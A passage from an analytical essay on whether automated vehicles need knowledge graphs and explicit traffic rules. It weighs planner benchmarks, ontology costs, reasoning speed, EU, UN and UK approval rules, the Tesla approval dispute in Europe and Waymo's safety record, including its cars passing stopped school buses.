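The results on harder tests are more encouraging. On a subset of nuScenes with many turns, the average collision rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. For plans four to six seconds ahead on the whole test set, it fell from 1.46% to 0.65%. These differences are large enough to take seriously, though they still come from open-loop tests.

NS-Plan also drove in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. The language model updated its rules every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, and the solver made a decision ten times a second. The success rate rose from 18.11% to 21.82%, or from about 40 routes to 48. This is better evidence than the open-loop scores because the planner's mistakes affected the situations it faced later, but it still failed on almost four routes in five.

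### Comparison with planners that use no graph

SimLingo, from the *GraphPilot* experiments, drove the same 220-route benchmark without any graph or logic.

| Planner | Explicit relations or rules | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | none | 44.54 | 16.71% |
| MomAD | none | 47.91 | 18.11% |
| NS-Plan | logic program while driving | 50.24 | 21.82% |
| SimLingo | none | 87.4 | 72% |
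| SimLingo, best graph version | scene graphs in training only | 88.9 | 73% |

Part of this gap must come from training data. NS-Plan was trained on the benchmark's basic training set, while SimLingo used its own collection of more than 1.5 million frames. Even so, the difference between SimLingo and MomAD is about 17 times as large as the difference between NS-Plan and MomAD. SimLingo dates from 2025, so it may no longer be the best planner on this benchmark.

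The driving-risk graph looks more competitive. Its planning score of 64.18 is close to the 64.98 of nuVLA, an end-to-end model from the team that created the benchmark. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing scores directly, because the official test scenes were unavailable and they tested on scenes they had held out themselves. The same caution applies to the collision scores. The reasoner's advice raised the planner's collision score from 86.22, lower than any of the six published models in the paper's comparison, to 90.29. That is still below nuVLA's 94.87 and the scores of two other models without a knowledge graph.

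The logic may still help a strong planner, since the failures that remain after millions of training frames could be the rare cases that people can describe in a rule. Neither NS-Plan nor the driving-risk graph tests this. Researchers could test it by adding Clingo's decisions or the 177 risk rules to SimLingo and counting how many of its roughly 60 failed routes it then completes.

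## What does a knowledge graph cost, and what does it leave out?

Even if explicit rules help a strong planner, somebody has to write them, agree on what their terms mean and update them when laws, roads or sensors change. Manas and Paschke list scalability and "extensive manual engineering" as the limitations of the knowledge-graph and ontology methods in their survey. Other objections concern speed, coverage and lost information. The broadest objection is that learned systems tend to overtake hand-built knowledge.

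### Who writes the ontology?

The best-known figures on effort come from Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. According to the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the original estimate was 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. By June 2017, Cyc had taken about 1,000 person-years and $120 million, and contained 21 million axioms and rules.

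That is about $5.70 for each axiom or rule. At that price, the 177 rules in the driving-risk graph by Liu and colleagues would have cost about $1,000, barely enough to pay an engineer and a traffic lawyer for a day. Cyc's average is so low because each staff member added about a hundred items per working day, most of them probably simple. Heiko Paulheim, who has estimated the cost of several knowledge graphs, warns in Wright's *Great Innovative Idea* (2018) that different assumptions could produce different results.

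A driving rule takes much longer to write. Westhofen and colleagues describe the steps for their rule about cyclists who ride over a pedestrian crossing as if they had priority. The people involved first agree on which law applies, who counts as a bicyclist, what marks a pedestrian crossing and what "riding over" means. The ontology in their example has no class for bicyclists, so somebody defines a bicyclist as a human who rides a bicycle. "Rides" then needs a definition too, and this continues until sensors can detect or software can compute every remaining term. The researchers had done this for only a small part of their catalogue of phenomena associated with accidents.

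Developers would have to do some of this labour even without a graph. Suppose a safety case cites a detector's low rate of missed pedestrians, but the people who labelled the test images didn't count wheelchair users as pedestrians. The figure then gives no information about wheelchair users. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the whole safety case has to define "pedestrian" the same way the labels do.

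A cost model from aerospace gives an idea of when a knowledge graph saves more labour than it takes to build. *LLM-Enhanced Semantic Data Integration of Electronic Component Qualifications in the Aerospace Domain* (2026) compares three ways of checking whether electronic components have the right qualifications. An engineer needs about 40 minutes per component by hand, and 15 minutes with a language model that searches the documents. A knowledge graph combined with a language model reduces this to 5 minutes, but took about 60 person-days to set up. With eight-hour days, the graph recovers its set-up time after about 820 components compared with working by hand, and after at most 2,900 compared with the language model alone. A graph used to check thousands of recorded drives could recover its set-up time in the same way. The saving is harder to calculate for a graph on board a car, because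 it would have to come from accidents avoided or from easier approval.

### A graph of 3.4 minutes of driving

In *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes*, Nowara, Manzour and Elias (2026) describe building a small knowledge graph to help other programs predict what nearby vehicles will do, such as change lanes or brake. They took the basic structure from the earlier nuScenes graph by Mlodzian and colleagues and added three relations, each with a short list of permitted labels.

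| Relation | Labels | How the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Motion towards the car | Approaching, receding, stationary | Change in distance from the car over half a second, with less than 0.5 m counting as stationary |
| Position | Eight zones around the car | Limits of 3 m lengthways and 1.75 m sideways, out to a range of 50 m |
| Collision risk | High, medium, low | Distance divided by closing speed: under 4 s, from 4 to 10 s, or longer |

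The program reads the recordings, converts them to a neutral format, assembles the objects in each scene, computes the three relations, and exports the facts and the ontology as one file. In one scene, a vehicle is 19.0 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 6.4 m/s, which leaves 2.97 seconds to a collision, so the program labels the risk high. One second later, the gap is 15.6 metres and closing at 2.5 m/s, which leaves 6.27 seconds, so the program changes the label to medium.

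Ten short recordings, with 404 frames half a second apart, produced 211,335 triples, or roughly a thousand for every second of driving. The graph grows this quickly partly because each object gets a new node in every frame where it appears, so the 911 objects in the recordings became 18,538 nodes.

Nowara and colleagues checked whether the labels made sense together. In 92.5% of cases, an object's movement over the next half second matched its motion label. Of the high-risk objects within range, 89.2% were ahead of the car. Most of the others were approaching from the side or from behind, and the program labeled them high-risk because it uses straight-line distance and ignores the vehicles' paths.

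The checks don't catch a problem with how "stationary" is defined. The program measures an object's distance from the automated car, so a lorry driving ahead at the same speed as the car is labelled "stationary". If an engineer combined this graph with a rule that lets the car cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, the rule could apply to a lorry moving at 80 km/h. The graph and the rule don't contradict each other, so a reasoner wouldn't report an error. Somebody has to read the definition and notice that it doesn't match what the rule's author meant.

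Building the graph from recordings was also easier than building one in a moving car, because people had already labelled and tracked every object in them. The ontology can't yet express relations between two other road users, such as one yielding to another, and the researchers haven't tested whether the graph improves predictions.

### Can companies share the work, or automate it?

With a shared ontology, companies would not each have to start from scratch. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development and testing, has published OpenXOntology, a set of common terms for its simulation standards, written in OWL, with a user guide and examples. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the ontology separates basic concepts (such as physical objects), road-traffic concepts and the needs of particular applications, so that companies can reuse the general parts. Manas and Paschke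 expect templates like this to reduce development effort. But ASAM still lists the ontology's status as "Concept" and describes it as the project group's view of how a future ontology should look.

A standard also doesn't end disagreements about modelling. *Traffic-Domain Video Question Answering with Automatic Captioning* (2023) considered ASAM's ontology but chose another, mainly because ASAM's attaches beginnings and endings to participants such as cars rather than to events. If a car brakes, stops and then turns, ASAM's ontology gives that one car three beginnings and needs another way to tell them apart. Westhofen and colleagues instead created a new individual for each moment, with a relation to show that two individuals are the same car. All three approaches can work, but rules written for one won't run on data written for another without translation. Luettin and colleagues called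 in 2022 for automotive ontologies and datasets to be harmonised, but the 2026 build suggests that researchers still find reasons to write their own.

Language models could write some of an ontology. In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) removed the axioms from nine published ontologies and asked twelve models to restore five kinds of axiom, given the names of the classes and relations. The average F1 score was 0.359 for subclasses, 0.095 for pairs of classes that can't overlap, 0.038 for axioms about what a relation's subject must be, and 0.030 for axioms about its object. A railway ontology, the closest of the nine to road traffic, had the lowest average, at 0.055. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.197, and about three quarters of the axioms it proposed weren't in the original.

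These scores probably understate what a current model could do. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and received no documents about the subject, and the scoring was strict. For example, if an ontology states that a pizza is a food and a food is a thing, a model got no credit for answering that a pizza is a thing. Researchers have no standard way to evaluate ontologies that language models help to write, as *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) notes from a review of the field, so it is hard to say how much newer models have improved.

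The errors about subjects and objects are the most worrying for a car. A reasoner derives new facts from such axioms, which is how a tree with flashing red lights became a vehicle in an earlier example. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) lists related faults in generated ontologies. Suppose a model enters both "school bus" and "level crossing" as the subject of "shows flashing red lights", meaning that either can show them. OWL joins the two entries with "and", so the reasoner concludes that every school bus with flashing red lights is also a level crossing.

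People still have to check what a language model adds to an ontology. *OntoExtend* (2026) uses language models to extend an existing ontology, so engineers spend less time writing axioms and more time validating them. The engineers judged some of the output incomplete and had to refine it by hand. This approach should save labour, but checking an axiom about right of way requires as much knowledge of traffic law as writing it.

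### Is a reasoner fast enough?

OWL 2 DL restricts the full OWL language so that a reasoner can always finish, but reasoning can still be extremely slow in the worst case. Its main reasoning problems are N2EXPTIME-complete, which means the number of steps can grow like 2^(2ⁿ), where n is the size of the input, even on an imaginary computer that always guesses correctly. For n = 5 this is about 4 billion steps, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion.

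Designers can avoid this by giving up features. OWL 2 has three smaller profiles, EL, QL and RL. In EL and RL, standard tasks such as checking consistency take polynomial time. QL lets a program answer queries by rewriting them for an ordinary database. Reasoning in Datalog, a simple language of IF-THEN rules, also takes polynomial time if the rules stay fixed and only the facts increase. The school-bus rule has three variables, so with n entities there are at most n³ ways to fill them in, or a million for 100 entities. A good reasoner skips nearly all of these by looking up matching triples. If the rules can grow too, the worst case for Datalog becomes exponential, because the number of variables is in the exponent.

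Moving traffic makes the problem larger. Morignot and Nashashibi explain that the logic behind OWL can't represent a fact that is true now and false a moment later, so they divided time into steps and had the reasoner infer the next motion from the preceding situation and motion. Rules about longer periods need several steps at once. Westhofen and colleagues consider a busy scene with 280 individuals, which becomes 25,200 individuals when sampled three times a second for 30 seconds (the paper gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake), with about 635 million possible pairs. They reduce the number by reasoning about each moment separately, then keeping only the individuals that matter for rules about time.

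A planner commonly has about 100 milliseconds for each cycle, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. In NS-Plan, the system by Wei and AbdAlmageed, the solver chooses an action and a speed in 2.46 milliseconds, which is fast enough. But the language model takes about a second to write rules for a scene, so NS-Plan runs it in the background and requests new rules every 1.5 seconds.

If each request took a second in a real car, the solver would be using rules written for a scene between 1 and 2.5 seconds old. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds. The solver receives new facts in every cycle, and its fixed safety rules don't depend on the language model. But if a child ran into the road, the car would have to rely on those fixed rules until the language model's next update. Wei and AbdAlmageed measured the whole planner at ten frames per second without the language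 model, using an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor.

Reusing earlier calculations can save a great deal of time. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026), in *Right in Time*, tested a program that applies traffic rules to drones over New York. For each of 40,000 points, it computes the probability that a drone there would obey all the rules, such as keeping 200 metres from hospitals and 100 metres from ships and other drones. The original version recalculated everything after each change, which took about 42 seconds. The new version stores intermediate results and recalculates only those that depend on the changed input, so it rarely repeats the calculations for hospitals, which don't move. It updates the probability map about ten times a second on a desktop computer, though some updates are slower when new data about ships arrive.

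The gain might be smaller in a car, because a car's distance from everything around it changes as it drives. The drones' rule set was also very short. But the experiment shows that a fault in the program, rather than a limit of logic, can cause a run time of 42 seconds.

The timings in *From Scene Graphs to Answers* start after the program has loaded a finished scene graph. This is reasonable for comparing ways to answer questions, but in a car, the time needed to build the graph counts too.

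### Billions of situations

Suppose an ontology has 20 classes and 10 relations, each linking two things. The subject and the object can each belong to any class, so the number of types of triple is

20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000.

One of these types might be "a bus is ahead of a cyclist". If a situation consists of three different types, the number of possible situations is

(4,000 × 3,999 × 3,998) / 6 ≈ 10.7 billion.

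An engineer who reviewed one every second, day and night, would need about 340 years. Real ontologies have far more than 20 classes, and real scenes far more than three facts.

This count exaggerates the work, though. Many of the combinations are impossible, such as a traffic light overtaking a tram. Nobody writes a separate rule for each situation either. A rule with one condition, such as a bus being ahead of a cyclist, applies to all of the roughly 8 million sets of three that include that type of triple. A rule about vehicles also covers cars, buses and lorries without naming them.

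The difficulty returns when rules have exceptions. The 177 rules in the driving-risk graph form 15,576 pairs and more than 900,000 sets of three. A reasoner can check for conflicts by constructing a scene for each pair, as with the school bus and the police officer, but a person has to decide which rule should take precedence. Adding a rule means checking it against all 177 existing ones.

Some situations fall outside the vocabulary. NS-Plan's solver can choose among nine actions and six speeds, none of which involves reversing. If the car met a lorry on a road too narrow for both, the language model couldn't suggest backing up, even if it had learned in training that this was sensible. The vocabulary can also lack objects. A mattress on the motorway may have no class, in which case no rule covers it. Engineers can add a broad class such as "obstacle" and a rule against hitting obstacles,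 which protects the car from the mattress but may also make it brake hard for a plastic bag.

Westhofen and colleagues propose a way to fill the gaps. Researchers look for dangerous encounters in recorded traffic and check whether a known phenomenon explains each one. If none does, they add a new phenomenon to the ontology, and they repeat this until unexplained encounters become rare. This assumes that the number of phenomena is finite and that each one leaves a trace in the data.

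A standard statistical estimate from I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives an idea of what such a search misses. If 10 of 1,000 recorded encounters have a cause that occurs only once in the data, the chance that the next encounter has an entirely new cause is about 10/1,000, or 1%. That may be acceptable for a tool that sorts recordings, but a fleet with thousands of dangerous encounters a year would have dozens that the ontology can't describe.

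Designers can also use a network for whatever the graph doesn't cover, as *From Scene Graphs to Answers* does for questions about traffic scenes. This keeps the system working, but the network then handles the unusual situations, where proponents most wanted explicit knowledge to help. And if a detector has misidentified an object, the solver can return a valid answer about the wrong object, so the system never falls back on the network.

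### What the symbols leave out

A knowledge graph may not distinguish a pedestrian who is about to cross from one who is not. Suppose two people are standing at the kerb, one waiting for a friend with her back to the road, the other leaning forward and looking for a gap in the traffic. A human driver would watch the second more closely, but the graph may contain the same triples for both, recording only a stationary pedestrian beside the road.

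Let G(x) be the graph that the system builds from a scene x, and D the decision that it derives from the graph alone. Then

if G(x₁) = G(x₂), then D(G(x₁)) = D(G(x₂)).

The car cannot treat the two people differently, however much its rules improve, because the system lost the difference between them when it turned the scene into symbols.

The 2026 graph by Nowara and colleagues has this problem. In one scene it labels a pedestrian 8.4 metres away "stationary" in four successive frames and records nothing else about what the person is doing. A moving pedestrian can also get this label. Suppose the automated car is waiting and a pedestrian 10 metres straight ahead walks 0.7 metres sideways in half a second. The pedestrian's distance from the car grows by only about 2 centimetres, so the program labels them "stationary" even though they are crossing the road.

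Engineers can add the missing facts as new relations. In *Test-Time Coverage* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted driving knowledge that included waiting for a pedestrian who makes eye contact, covering the brake when passing parked cars, and treating a broken traffic light as a four-way stop. The draft was a list of short statements that still needed to be cleaned up and merged, but it shows that a language model can suggest subtle cues that an engineer might forget. The car also needs an eye-contact detector, and somebody has to decide how long a glance must last to count as eye contact.

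Storing probabilities instead of plain facts keeps more information. In the drone program by Kohaut and colleagues, the position of each object is uncertain, and the rules produce a probability of compliance instead of a yes or no. In the school bus example, the planner would receive a 60% chance that the lights are flashing, whereas an ordinary graph would either include the triple or omit it. The planner would still need a threshold for stopping, and the figure is useful only if lights that the detector rates at 60% are flashing about 60% of the time.

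Hybrid systems go further and let the network use the camera data as well. NS-Plan adds the solver's decision to the camera features as a list of numbers, rather than replacing them, so the planner can still respond to a pedestrian's posture if training has taught it to. The systems that give a language model scene graphs or derived risks along with the camera images work similarly.

This largely answers the objection about lost information, but it weakens verifiability. A planner that uses details outside the graph can depart from the graph's rules because of them, and no proof about the graph can exclude that. A veto layer is a better compromise in this respect. The network plans with all the information available to it, and the graph needs only enough information to identify a forbidden plan. The veto can't help with the person at the kerb, but it doesn't reduce the network's ability to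 detect them.

### Will learning overtake hand-built rules?

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that many opponents of hand-built knowledge rely on. Sutton observes that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but as computing power gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, eventually do better. The hand-built parts then tend to hinder further progress. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

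The history of Cyc fits this argument, since language models trained on text now answer questions that require the common sense its staff spent decades trying to encode. Some driving results fit it too. SimLingo, trained on more than 1.5 million frames without a graph, far outscored NS-Plan, which uses a logic program, and switching to a newer detector improved the recognition of road users much more than adding logical requirements did. For perception and prediction, I think Sutton's argument is close to decisive. A company with a limited budget should probably buy more varied data before it pays people to write down what a cyclist looks like or how drivers usually behave.

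Traffic law is different because people make it and can change it. A network can learn how a ball rolls from enough recordings because the ball will roll the same way next year. But if a legislature lowers a speed limit from Monday, earlier recordings show drivers obeying the old limit, and more of them won't help. Sutton's own examples are consistent with this distinction. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess strategy by playing against itself and surpassed programs full of human advice, but its programmers gave it the rules of the game.

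Defenders of the graph can add that performance and assurance are different goals. A planner with a higher driving score may still run red lights, as one did after training with scene graphs. An approval authority may want to know whether the car will ever pass a school bus with flashing lights, which an average score doesn't show. An explicit check can give part of the answer, as long as the detector reports the lights, even if the check never improves the driving.

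This reply supports only a modest version of the proposal, in which engineers write a small set of rules for duties they can state clearly. That version would also limit the problems of labour, speed and coverage. The reply doesn't justify building an ontology of everything a driver knows. It also doesn't show that the rules have to be in a knowledge graph, since engineers could write the same checks in ordinary code, or give a language model the text of the new law. Assurance may also improve with scale. If a long enough record on the road can satisfy an authority, a manufacturer may not need the explicit rules either, and driverless fleets are now building up such records.

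## Can driverless cars be approved and run safely without one?

Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, and about a dozen EU countries have accepted a Tesla system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human supervises. Neither company has publicly described a knowledge graph in its cars. If authorities approve such systems, and the cars crash less than people do, a graph isn't necessary for approval or for safety, though explicit rules of some other kind might still be.

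### What must a manufacturer explain under EU law?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area or follow a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers could at first register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. The European Commission lifted that limit in March 2026 only for automated parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

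The vehicle must obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in. The manufacturer must explain the vehicle's functions and control strategies to the approval authority, and must analyse how the vehicle makes decisions that comply with those rules. It must also list every input variable and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. Engineers could do this fairly well for a planner that works from a list of objects. A network that plans a path directly from camera images takes millions of pixel values as inputs, so the manufacturer would presumably list each camera as one input and describe its effect in general terms.

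Beyond these design requirements, the vehicle must log certain occurrences, such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or an abandoned lane change. Each entry includes the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". Of the regulation's performance and documentation requirements, this comes closest to requiring explainable decisions, but it isn't very close, because an entry such as "obstacle ahead" would seem to be enough even if there was no obstacle. If a car drove smoothly past a stopped school bus, none of the listed occurrences would necessarily apply, and the log might contain no entry for it.

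The authority can test much of the behaviour without looking inside the system. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car. The regulation's figures correspond to a simple formula, under which the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the car's braking (6 m/s²), ρ the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ the time it needs to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, this gives 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. An examiner can stage this on a test track and see whether the cars touch. A neural network and a rule-based planner face the same test, and neither has to give a reason.

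The regulation suggests an overall safety target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. By the calculation used earlier for miles, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this from driving alone, or nearly three and a half years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. No manufacturer will do that before its first sale, so the regulation lets manufacturers use other measures and requires them to collect safety data once the vehicles are in service.

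Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European regulators have responded to systems they can't fully inspect by limiting where the vehicle may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and relying on road testing and surveillance after release. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that continues on the road.

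That is a serious criticism, and an advocate of knowledge graphs could use it, since explicit rules would let an authority settle some but not all questions before release. An authority could check the rule about school buses against the law in an afternoon, but it would still have to observe cars on the road to learn how often their cameras miss the lights.

### The UN rules and the British Act

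In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members and Japan. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to turn into domestic law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, both require a manufacturer to present a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

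A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The minutes are on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Under these rules, a manufacturer could submit a proof from a reasoner as evidence, or equally simulations and road data. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an authority would have to prefer the proof.

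This may change, because in October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group consider special requirements for end-to-end systems. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Luettin and colleagues made similar complaints in 2022, and now a government that helps to write the rules is making them. The proposal is at an early stage, and sets out a way to identify the issues but names no remedy. The group has put end-to-end systems on the agenda of its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.

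In the same month, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, which would regulate AI through requirements for how the manufacturer manages data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need special test procedures for AI products or a new approval for each model update. If regulators take this route, whether people can read a system's decisions would matter less than how well the manufacturer runs its development.

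Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, and a company takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then. The Act imposes no general duty to explain individual driving decisions, but it lets authorities demand information from the company and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. A derivation trace would be useful to an inspector, but the inspector would have to work with whatever the company had recorded.

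UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that only assist a driver. When such a system starts a manoeuvre itself, it "shall be designed to follow the national traffic rules". The regulation uses "shall be designed to" for requirements that authorities can check more easily by examining the design, for example its control strategies, than by watching the car. Written traffic rules would be natural evidence for such a check. Authorities have much less design to examine in a network that has learned to drive from recordings.

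But the same regulation accepts that the system may not be able to obey all traffic rules, because they are complex and differ between countries. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. So although the regulation offers the best legal opportunity for machine-readable traffic law, it also removes much of the pressure to adopt it as long as a human is watching.

### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

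Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system Tesla Assisted Driving in autumn 2026. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but has to watch the road and remains responsible. Jakobi (2026) explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the system doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, so the Dutch vehicle authority RDW gave it a provisional approval on 10 April 2026 under an EU exemption procedure. Other countries may recognise that approval while the Commission examines whether the system is equally safe. Twelve had done so by early December, most recently Italy.

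A committee of member states may now decide for the whole EU. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee's meeting had moved to 15 December. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months. France, which had been one of the sharpest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). On 2 December, Jakobi had reported a letter in which the Commission wrote that everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary before an EU-wide release.

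Tesla has already made several changes for Europe. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. The maximum is now 10%, and the setting resets to zero each time the car starts. Above 130 km/h the driver must hold the wheel, and warnings about inattention come earlier.

The speed change bears on the argument about explicit rules. Regulators objected to a number, and Tesla replaced it with a smaller one, which required neither an ontology nor new recordings of drivers who exceed the limit by less. A company that trains one network for the whole driving task evidently still keeps some limits it can set by hand, and those were the easiest part of the system for an outsider to read, dispute and change.

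Tesla argues mainly from outcomes. GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* gives the company's figure that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system than with manual driving alone. This is a maximum, so it doesn't show the typical difference. It also describes a car with a human ready to intervene, and people may use the system more on easy roads, where they would have fewer collisions anyway. The system may well reduce collisions, but the figure can't show by how much, or how safely the software would drive by itself.

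RDW relied on more than Tesla's figures. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. Since the approval, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", and RDW was requiring monthly reports from Tesla instead of annual ones.

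The significance of the 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) depends on what RDW means by "relevant", which it doesn't define. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 18 times the American average, so the record provides almost no evidence about the risk of death. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, we would expect 11 or 12 injuries over that distance. If RDW means that there were none, this is good evidence that the car and driver are safe together, although Dutch roads are safer than American ones.

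The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wants governments to delay approval. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) says no public evidence shows a benefit beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It cites two American investigations into the US version, one about running red lights and one about failing to warn drivers when the cameras are degraded, and Dutch drivers who have filmed the car crossing solid lines. It also warns that drivers grow less attentive as the system seems more capable, and notes that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes across the continent. GB News reports that RDW responded to the American evidence by saying the European software is "NOT comparable" with the American version.

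Engineers can write down the rules for red lights and solid lines, and a layer that checked every plan against them could prevent some violations if the car had detected the light or the line. Most of the other objections would remain, such as the concern that a driver may fall asleep. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) contains nine questions. Three ask for evidence or descriptions to be made public, two of them about the driver-monitoring system. The other six concern matters such as tests in other EU countries, driving at night and the American investigations. None asks the authority to explain why the car made a particular decision.

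Secrecy is the larger obstacle to explanation at present. RDW states that it can't always give substantive information because manufacturers share commercially sensitive material with it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes from October 2025. In each, a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane, another vehicle hit it and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's reports confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but Tesla had redacted the software version and the account of what happened as confidential business information. A reasoner might have recorded why the cars stopped, but Tesla could have redacted that record too.

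### What do the deployed cars contain?

The three companies whose designs came up earlier differ in how much they leave to learning.

| Company | Learned part | Map | Explicit rules or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Model trained end to end, which also outputs objects and road layout | Detailed map prepared in advance | Separate layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic law |
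| Tesla | One end-to-end network | No high-definition map | In Europe, a cap on speeding and a duty to hold the wheel above 130 km/h |
| Wayve | One network for the whole task | No high-definition map | Little public detail |

Waymo calls its checking layer AI-based, so outsiders can't tell how much of it engineers wrote by hand. Still, a layer that rejects paths that break traffic law does the job Horrocks proposes for a reasoner, so Waymo isn't proof that learning alone is enough.

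Waymo's map comes even closer to being a knowledge graph. In the map data Waymo publishes for researchers, each lane has an identifier, a type, a speed limit and lists of the lanes that lead into and out of it, and each stop sign's entry lists the lanes it controls. An engineer could rewrite those entries as triples such as (stop sign 4, controls, lane 17) without adding any information. The map data has no formal ontology or reasoner, and it may differ from what the cars use. But under the inclusive definition that Hogan and colleagues adopt, a map of this kind is arguably a knowledge graph, which would mean that the most experienced driverless fleet relies on one.

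Tesla and Wayve do without high-definition maps, which is cheaper. Japan's paper for the UN group lists lower dependence on these maps among the benefits of end-to-end systems, because it reduces the cost of deployment. These two companies would therefore be the better test of whether driverless cars need a knowledge graph. But humans have supervised most of their driving so far, so their records can't yet answer that question.

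### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the longest record without a driver, at more than 200 million miles. The most careful published comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities is by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees. It covers 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. They took the human crash rates from police data, left out motorways, and adjusted for Waymo's cars driving more in some districts than in others. They also added an estimate of human drivers' injury crashes not reported to the police. For Waymo, they counted every crash, including those that another driver caused.

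Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less common, but there were so few that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. No plausible change in the adjustments would turn the 92% reduction into an increase, although the adjustments are open to argument and a company studying its own product has an interest in the result.

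Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers, because one more or one fewer would change the result greatly. At the American average, human drivers would have about two fatal outcomes in 200 million miles. People have died in crashes that involved a Waymo, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo.

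This record is strong evidence that a car can be safer than human drivers in its own cities without the OWL ontology and reasoner that the full proposal describes. It doesn't show that explicit checks are useless, because Waymo uses them. The company could show how much these checks contribute by publishing how often the checking layer rejects a path and what would have happened in simulation if the car had followed it.

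### Why did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses?

A good average safety record can hide a fault that the law treats as very serious. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. In December Waymo issued a software recall for about 3,000 cars. Violations continued in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry.

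The school-bus rule in the first section seems well suited to these cases, but whether it would have prevented them depends on which facts the cars had.

Waymo said its car in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which it couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign. If so, a knowledge graph would have lacked the triple about the lights, and the rule would have failed as it does when low sun hides the lights.

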